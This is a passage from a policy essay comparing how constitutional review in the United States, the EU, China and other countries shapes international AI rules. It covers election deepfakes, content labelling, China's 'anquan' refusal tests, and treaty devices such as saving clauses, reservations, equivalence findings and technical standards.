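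A court struck down AB 2839 even though it had the state-of-mind element that Minnesota's undressing law lacks. Careful drafting helps a legislature much less when a law restricts political speech.

Minnesota's similar 2023 election law is still in force for procedural reasons. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it. The trial judge found that Kohls had no standing, or personal stake in the case, because he labels his videos as parody and they wouldn't deceive anyone, according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law because Franson had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian law firm, then asked the full court to rehear the case.

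South Korea went much further than California. Since January 2024, it has banned making or spreading realistic AI-generated video, images or sound for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even with a label. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $35,000. Outside that period, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them. An American court would certainly strike this down. South Korea's Constitutional Court might also narrow it, since in 2011 it ruled that officials could not apply a 180-day ban on campaign material to internet posts. But the deepfake ban has a better chance of surviving because it covers only realistic fakes and lasts half as long.

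The EU does not ban election deepfakes, but the AI Act requires whoever publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. For obvious satire, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. A stricter French law from 2018 lets a judge order the removal of false claims within 48 hours during the three months before a national vote. The Constitutional Council, the French court that reviews statutes, upheld it only for claims that are manifestly false and manifestly risk changing the result, and it excluded opinion, parody and exaggeration.

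Two jurisdictions with proportionality review therefore chose very different rules, and California tried to go further than the EU. The courts' method of review affects which of these rules survive, but evidently doesn't determine which rules legislators want. A shared ban on election deepfakes has almost no chance of including the United States, but a shared disclosure rule like the EU's might include it if the notice stays small.

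### Labels on AI-generated content

China, the EU and California all require AI companies to put a hidden mark in the files their models generate, so that software can detect where a file came from. Some also require a visible label.

| | EU, AI Act Article 50 | China, labelling measures | California, SB 942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | August 2026, the date legislators set after a delay |
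| Hidden mark | Any effective technical method | Data naming the provider and numbering the file | Data naming the provider and system, with the time and an identifier |
| Visible label | Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it, as must publishers of some texts on public matters | Providers must label content that could mislead people | Providers must offer users a label |
| Checks by platforms | None under this article | Required | Required from 2027 |

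Rules for marking AI-generated content vary a lot. The EU's cover text as well as images, while California's exclude text and apply only to companies with more than a million monthly users. In China, a platform that finds hidden data marking content as AI-generated must tell viewers, and must add a weaker warning if it only suspects that the content is AI-generated. EU lawmakers considered giving older systems until February 2027 to comply, but settled on 2 December, according to European Parliament and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). South Korea's AI law also requires notices on AI-generated content.

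A requirement to put a hidden mark in AI output is the content rule that legal systems are most likely to share. It doesn't affect what anyone may say, so it would be easy to justify in a court that applies proportionality review. In the United States, the mark would be a company's factual statement about its own product, like the training data summaries. American judges might even doubt that data no person reads is compelled speech. An engineer could also satisfy all three rules with one block of data in the file.

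In America, a duty to add a visible label is legally safer if it falls on the toolmaker rather than on a speaker with a political message, such as Kohls, or if the user can decline the label, as in California.

Chinese providers may give a user a file without a visible label only if they keep a record of the request for at least six months. A shared standard that put users' identities into the mark on a file would conflict with EU data protection law and with *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the US Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A mark that identifies only the tool avoids both conflicts.

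Labelling is the rule that countries can most easily share, but it is also one of the least protective. Anyone can remove a label stored as hidden data by taking a screenshot, unless the developer also builds a watermark into the picture itself, and the people who most want to deceive will use open models that add no mark. A label also doesn't help a woman shown in a fake nude picture, who suffers whether or not viewers know it is fake.

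### What "safety" covers in China

Constitutional courts can narrow a shared content rule so much that it no longer serves its purpose. In China, nobody outside the government and the Party can narrow such a rule, so it may remain too broad.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity. They also forbid content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, and violent or obscene content. A company whose public service could influence opinion has to pass an *anquan* assessment. *Anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials use the word for AI safety as well as national security.

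TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained how to do the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard in force since November 2025 keeps its approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, of which eight concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and accuracy in medical services. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 values and discrimination risks, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these.

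Suppose the G20 agreed that every frontier model must pass a "content safety" test with a 95 percent refusal rate, but let each country write the questions. A Chinese question bank of the minimum size, 500 questions, could have 20 each on subversion, harm to the national image and separatism. A Western model that answered those 60 questions, on topics such as Taiwan's independence, but refused all the others, such as requests for bomb recipes or racist abuse, would score 88 percent and fail. A model trained to pass would have to avoid criticism of the Communist Party, which Europeans and Americans would regard as a defect. In a September 2025 evaluation, the US government's AI testing centre faulted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for repeating misleading Party narratives, which they did about four times as often as the American models.

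Each government could truthfully report that it applies the shared test. American and European courts would strike down a law that made a model refuse political criticism, and they would read a vague word like "safety" narrowly to avoid having to do so. A Chinese judge could decline to apply the measures only if they conflicted with a statute, and the Cybersecurity Law contains much the same political prohibitions.

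American officials also bring politics into model rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral, and the order treats diversity programmes as an example of bias. The order covers only government purchases, so companies that don't want federal customers can ignore it. If officials used the order to punish a company's speech, the company could challenge it in court.

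Chinese and Western rules overlap on some content. Since 2021, China's Civil Code has forbidden using technology to forge someone's likeness in violation of their portrait rights, so a ban on undressing tools would need little new law there. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) also covers the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. But it uses the word *anquan* for all of these, as the content rules do for criticism of the Party. If a negotiator asks China to commit to AI *anquan*, China will probably agree quickly, and the commitment will cover both these risks and criticism of the Party.

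## Ways to write a standard that both kinds of system can keep

Treaty drafters can work around constitutional differences without using a vague word like *anquan*, and some of the alternatives still impose a real duty. Drafters need these alternatives because a treaty can't remove the differences. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court ruled that an agreement with Britain could not let a military court try the wife of an American air force sergeant, since no treaty overrides the Constitution. European judges also put their own basic law first. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that carried out UN Security Council sanctions, because it violated the rights of a man whose assets it froze.

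### Splitting off the contested part

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), a Council of Europe treaty, requires its parties to outlaw hacking, computer fraud and online child sexual abuse material, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. Many negotiators also wanted to outlaw racist propaganda on the internet, but some delegations objected on free speech grounds. The drafters put that ban in a separate, optional treaty, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003).

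Parties to the protocol must punish people who spread racist material through computers. The protocol also covers racist threats, racist insults and genocide denial. One of its exceptions lets a state decline to punish material that promotes discrimination without hatred or violence, if the state's free speech principles leave it no way to act. But no exception covers material that promotes hatred, most of which the First Amendment protects. The US government says the First Amendment prevents it from joining the protocol, according to CircleID's *Trump's Tweets Flouting the Cybercrime Treaty Curbs on Racist and Xenophobic Incitement* (2018).

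The split worked well for the main treaty. The United States ratified it in 2006, and Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). By June 2026 the protocol had 38 parties, and nine more states had signed but not ratified it, according to a Council of Europe status list (2026).

The United States is not the only country outside the protocol. Britain, Japan and Australia belong to the main convention but have neither signed nor joined the protocol, and Canada has signed but not ratified it. The risk of courts striking down a law that carries out the protocol can't explain all of these absences, because British judges could not do so and Canada's Supreme Court upheld a hate speech law in *Keegstra*.

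The Budapest Convention also addressed realistic computer-made images of child abuse before they became an AI problem. It treats them as child pornography but lets states exclude them. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on such images where no real child was involved. The United States then ratified the convention with a reservation that it would apply this part only as far as its Constitution allows.

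For AI, governments could put incident reporting, security for model weights, and tests for hacking and biological weapons capabilities into a main agreement, and leave undressing tools and election deepfakes to protocols. That makes sense only if the main agreement is worth having without the protocols. Police can fight hackers without a common rule on racist speech, and governments can probably guard against engineered pandemics without a common rule on deepfakes. But some contested duties are important to frontier safety. American judges may well block a requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk, and moving that requirement into a protocol would leave everyone outside government knowing much less.

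### Constitutional saving clauses

A constitutional saving clause requires a state to carry out a duty only as far as its constitution allows. The best-known example is Article 13 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which requires each party to ban all tobacco advertising "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles". A party whose constitution rules out a total ban must still restrict all tobacco advertising. The article also sets minimum duties, such as banning misleading advertisements and requiring health warnings on the others.

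Canada needed this clause because its Supreme Court had struck down a near-total advertising ban in 1995. Without the exception, Canada would have had to stay out or promise something its own judges had rejected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a clause that suits AI better because it covers inspections. Any party can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another state. The inspected state must allow the greatest possible access, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it allows less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way. The United States ratified the convention in 1997, and its implementing law provides for a warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry. No state has demanded a surprise inspection, so the clause is untested in a real dispute.

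A clause on approval before release could follow both approaches. It might read: "Each party shall require developers to obtain approval before releasing a model above the threshold. A party whose constitution does not permit this shall require 60 days' notice and access for testing." The United States could carry out the second sentence even if its courts treated model releases as speech. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause in developing a dangerous model. In the United States, that clause would also need a fallback, probably requiring the domestic agency to ask a judge for the order.

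The usual objection to saving clauses is that each government decides for itself what its constitution requires, so it may end up promising only what it would have done anyway. Germany provides some evidence for this. During the tobacco negotiations its delegation raised constitutional objections to a total ban on advertising, and Germany allowed cigarette billboards until 2022, when parliament banned them without amending the constitution. The objection is strongest against a blanket clause. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it reserved the right to do nothing that its Constitution prohibits "as interpreted by the United States". Several European governments protested that a state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

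A saving clause makes a duty meaningless only if nothing replaces the duty. Article 13 replaces the ban with restrictions, and the chemical convention replaces full access with other evidence. Drafters can also require a state to name the duty it can't perform and the court ruling that prevents it, and to report when the law changes. Germany would have had trouble naming such a ruling. Without a saving clause, a state will often stay out and owe nothing.

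### Reservations

When a state joins a treaty, it can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes one of its duties under the treaty. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit war propaganda and the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The United States ratified the covenant in June 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech its Constitution protects. It needed the reservation almost at once, because two weeks later the Supreme Court struck down the Minnesota cross-burning ordinance in *R.A.V.*

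Eleven European governments objected to parts of the American package, mainly to a reservation that let US states execute people for crimes committed as minors. The reservation to Article 20 caused little trouble. Some European countries had reservations to the same article, including Norway and Sweden, which did not want to ban war propaganda.

A reservation leaves the common text intact for everyone else, but a state normally has to make it when it joins. Suppose the United States ratified an AI treaty without a reservation, and its Supreme Court later struck down the law implementing one of the treaty's duties. The country would be in breach and could do little about it. With a saving clause, the duty would automatically shrink to the fallback. Bolivia faced a similar problem after its 2009 constitution protected the coca leaf, which a 1961 UN drug treaty restricts. It left the treaty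 and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation for coca chewing, a process that took about a year and a half. Fifteen states objected, too few to block the reservation.

Reservations therefore suit conflicts a government can foresee, such as one over a ban on election deepfakes, but they work badly for questions about model weights in the United States, because nobody knows yet how the Supreme Court will classify weights.

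### A choice of means

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention allows reservations only by federal states. They may limit their duties to fit the division of powers between their central and state governments, as long as the central government itself is bound. Under such a reservation, the US federal government would only have to inform California and New York of the duties that fall to them and encourage them to act.

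Private companies are the harder problem, and the convention lets each state choose how to regulate them. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts". When it signs or ratifies, it declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

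Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the treaty's negotiation from interviews with people involved. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on government use of AI, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported them. European negotiators gave way, partly because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of the treaty. American officials also wanted the treaty to cover national security, so that a country like China couldn't join without accepting limits in that area. The EU got its way on this point, and the final text exempts national security.

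The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) shows that a state must do little about companies. The duty is binding, but it doesn't necessarily require a new law, and voluntary measures can count. Each state also decides how to balance the competing interests, and the treaty is not meant to change any country's free speech standards. An American government could therefore ratify the treaty and cite the White House Accord as evidence that it is meeting the duty. An American court would have almost nothing to strike down, since it reviews domestic measures and the treaty doesn't require any particular one.

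Some of the convention's other exclusions matter for frontier models. It excludes national defence, and it excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use" unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. It is unclear whether a model that a company uses only in-house counts as available for use, and the strongest models are often used this way.

In late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, counting the EU, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs four more ratifications to enter into force. The EU declared that it will cover companies through the AI Act. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The United States signed on the first day and has made no declaration. Hoxtell considers American ratification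 highly unlikely under President Trump.

Critics think the compromise gave up too much. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, and campaign groups pointed out that companies design and run most of the systems that cause harm. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the drafters lowered the level of protection as they went along. But she argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker, and that the principles can guide how human rights law develops. That is plausible in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret its own, but it doesn't help much in the United States, where that court has no jurisdiction.

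### Recognising another system as equivalent

Two governments can also keep different rules and agree that one set is good enough for the other's purposes. The EU does this with personal data. Companies may send it freely to a country whose protection the EU has found "essentially equivalent" to its own.

The EU's Court of Justice has voided two such findings for the United States. *Schrems I* ended the first in 2015. *Schrems II* ended its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020 because American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and so failed proportionality review, and because Europeans had no independent court to complain to. Governments and businesses on both sides of the Atlantic wanted Privacy Shield to survive, but a complaint about Facebook by one Austrian privacy campaigner, Max Schrems, led to the ruling.

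The United States responded by adopting the judges' vocabulary. President Biden's order of October 2022 allows intelligence agencies to collect communications only when "necessary" for an approved priority and in a "proportionate" way. It also set up a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department to hear complaints from abroad. In July 2023 the European Commission accepted these safeguards as equivalent to EU protections. But the Justice Department's rules require the new court to interpret the order exclusively in light of American law and legal tradition. The two sides use the word "proportionate" without having agreed on its meaning.

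Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued to annul the 2023 decision. The EU's lower court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, as Allioui (2025) reports in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. He argued, among other things, that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The court thought review afterwards was enough. It required the American system to give people comparable protection, but not to use the same legal concepts. Latombe appealed on 31 October, and he wants the Court of Justice to annul the decision itself, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). In *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), WilmerHale expects major consequences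 for companies if the Court of Justice disagrees with the lower court. The appeal appears to be still pending.

So borrowed words can get an agreement past negotiators, and perhaps past a first court, but European judges eventually look at the institutions behind them. Those institutions can change quickly, because another president can revoke Biden's order, as President Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the arrangement politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

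Even so, a fragile arrangement can be useful. The first data agreement lasted fifteen years and the second four, and four years covers several generations of AI models. An agreement on AI evaluations might also be more likely to survive a court challenge than one on data. The Court of Justice examined American surveillance strictly because it affected the privacy of millions of people. A decision to accept an American hacking test as equivalent would mostly affect developers, who would welcome it. However, an agreement that let officials abroad read users' conversations would raise the same privacy concerns as *Schrems II*. The secrecy of the American testing framework would also be an obstacle.

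### Technical standards and trade law

A technical standard avoids constitutional trouble at first because nobody has to follow it. An ISO committee can publish a method for measuring how well a model hacks, and no court will review it. China, the United States and European countries all take part in ISO, while no AI treaty includes them all.

Trade law can then give the standard some force. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds the United States, the EU and China. Article 2.4 requires members that regulate a product to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim of the rules. Article 2.2 prohibits rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. The United States has therefore accepted a necessity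 test for its own statutes, though under trade law rather than rights law.

Both duties have led to changes in law. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines" although an international food standard allowed more. The EU then changed its rule. The United States lost a case over a law that made shops label meat with its country of origin. In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit upheld those labels against a free speech challenge, in the decision that widened *Zauderer* review, but trade judges found that the law discriminated against Canadian and Mexican livestock. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork after Canada and Mexico got permission to impose about $1 billion a year in tariffs.

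There are several reasons to expect less for AI. The agreement covers goods, and a model that people use over the internet looks more like a service, for which the trade rules are looser, although the EU did notify its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. There is also little to standardise yet. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British AI Security Institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. A standard could set out how to run and report a test long before anyone agrees on what score is too dangerous.

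A standard also becomes open to court review when a law makes it compulsory. American courts would review that law like any other, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that the official European standards behind EU product laws are part of EU law, which it can interpret. A method for measuring hacking ability should survive review in both places, but a list of topics a model must refuse to discuss would probably fail in an American court, even if many countries had voted for it.

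### One company policy worldwide

A European rule can affect Americans without any agreement between governments. The law professor Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. If the EU's rules are the strictest of any large market, and making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, a company will often sell the EU version everywhere.

Gmeiner (2026) argues in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, that several of the AI Act's main duties would face serious First Amendment obstacles if Congress enacted them. But the First Amendment restricts only the government. When a company chooses to follow EU rules in America, no American official has required it to, so there is no state action and a user who dislikes the result has no constitutional claim. Gmeiner concludes that the pressure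 will move to Congress.

This is a student's work, but its central step rests on settled law. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind even a private company running New York's public access television channels. The claim about the AI Act's duties is weaker, because American courts would probably uphold many of them, including mandatory testing and incident reporting.

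The economic step fits duties that shape how a company trains, tests or secures a model, because training a second frontier model for one market would be extremely expensive. It fits content settings much less well. xAI changed Grok's image tool in Minnesota alone, and a chatbot can refuse a question in Germany that it answers in the United States. Some companies prefer to withhold a model from a market, as Meta did when its Llama 4 licence excluded users based in the EU. Yet even content rules sometimes spread. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo soon banned most such items from all its auctions, while insisting that the order wasn't the reason. A federal judge in California declared the order unenforceable in 2001, after the ban, and an appeals court later dismissed the case.

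The US government objects to the whole arrangement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. That August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen companies about the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, warning that censoring Americans to satisfy such laws might count as an unfair or deceptive practice. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

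Defenders of the EU reply that its rules cover only what companies offer in Europe, and that the companies decide what to sell elsewhere. American rules also affect people in other countries, sometimes more abruptly. When the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew them for everybody. The EU's frontier duties are also mainly about testing and security, which don't limit what Americans can say or read. The American objection is much stronger against rules about content. If a developer trains one model to avoid answers that would break European hate speech laws, Americans, who never voted for those laws, get that model too.

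Users can't sue a company under the First Amendment for following a European safety policy in the United States. But if Washington acts on its objection and the Federal Trade Commission punishes the company for that policy, the punishment would be state action, and the company could argue that the government was interfering with its choices about what its model says.

### How the devices compare

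| Device | Who can join | How much duty survives | Can a court undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate protocol | Nearly everyone joins the main text | All of the main text, and nothing of the protocol for those outside it | Seldom, because the contested part is elsewhere |
| Saving clause | Any state | The fallback, if the text has one | A court can reduce the duty without putting the state in breach |
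| Reservation | Any state, if the treaty allows reservations | Everything except the reserved part | Yes, and a later ruling can put the state in breach |
| Choice of means | Any state, if it is willing | Very little for private companies | There is hardly anything to undo |
| Recognition as equivalent | Pairs of governments that trust each other | Most of it, while the recognition lasts | Yes, in the EU, and one person's complaint can be enough |
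| Technical standard | Everyone, including China | A common method, without a common limit | Only once a law makes it compulsory |
| Company policy | Any company that sells in the EU | Whatever is cheaper to do once | No, but the company can drop it outside the EU |

The approaches with the widest membership mostly preserve the least of a standard. A saving clause with a good fallback comes closest to avoiding this trade-off, and drafters can combine it with a separate protocol for content. Company policy is the only approach already used for frontier models on a large scale, and it depends on the EU continuing to enforce its rules.

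### Are courts the real obstacle?

Many of these precedents failed to bring in the United States for reasons that had little to do with judges. The United States signed the tobacco convention, which contained the saving clause, in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate. According to Hoxtell's account of the AI convention, American negotiators refused to bind companies because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI and the president had little existing power over the private sector. Britain, Canada and Japan sided with the United States, although none of them has American free speech law. Ratifying a treaty also requires the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the United States took 15 years to ratify the civil and political rights covenant and 40 to ratify the Genocide Convention.

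The data agreements are the best evidence on the other side. Both governments wanted them, but the Court of Justice ended two. Hate speech is a second case, because no American government could have carried out the racism protocol even if it had wanted to. Courts have also been the immediate obstacle inside the United States, where judges blocked laws that legislators in Minnesota and California had passed.

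Politics and the courts therefore tend to obstruct different things. Politics mostly determines whether a country takes on a duty at all, and is currently the larger obstacle to any treaty on frontier models that includes the United States. Courts matter more once a legislature has acted, and most of all for rules about content. Political and constitutional objections also get confused, because it is more respectable in a negotiation to cite a constitutional barrier than opposition from domestic companies.

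Negotiators of the Manchester Compact could find out whether a government's objection is constitutional or political by offering a saving clause with a specific fallback. A government whose only problem is its constitution should accept, since the clause removes that problem. If a government refuses, its objection is political, and better drafting won't persuade it to join.
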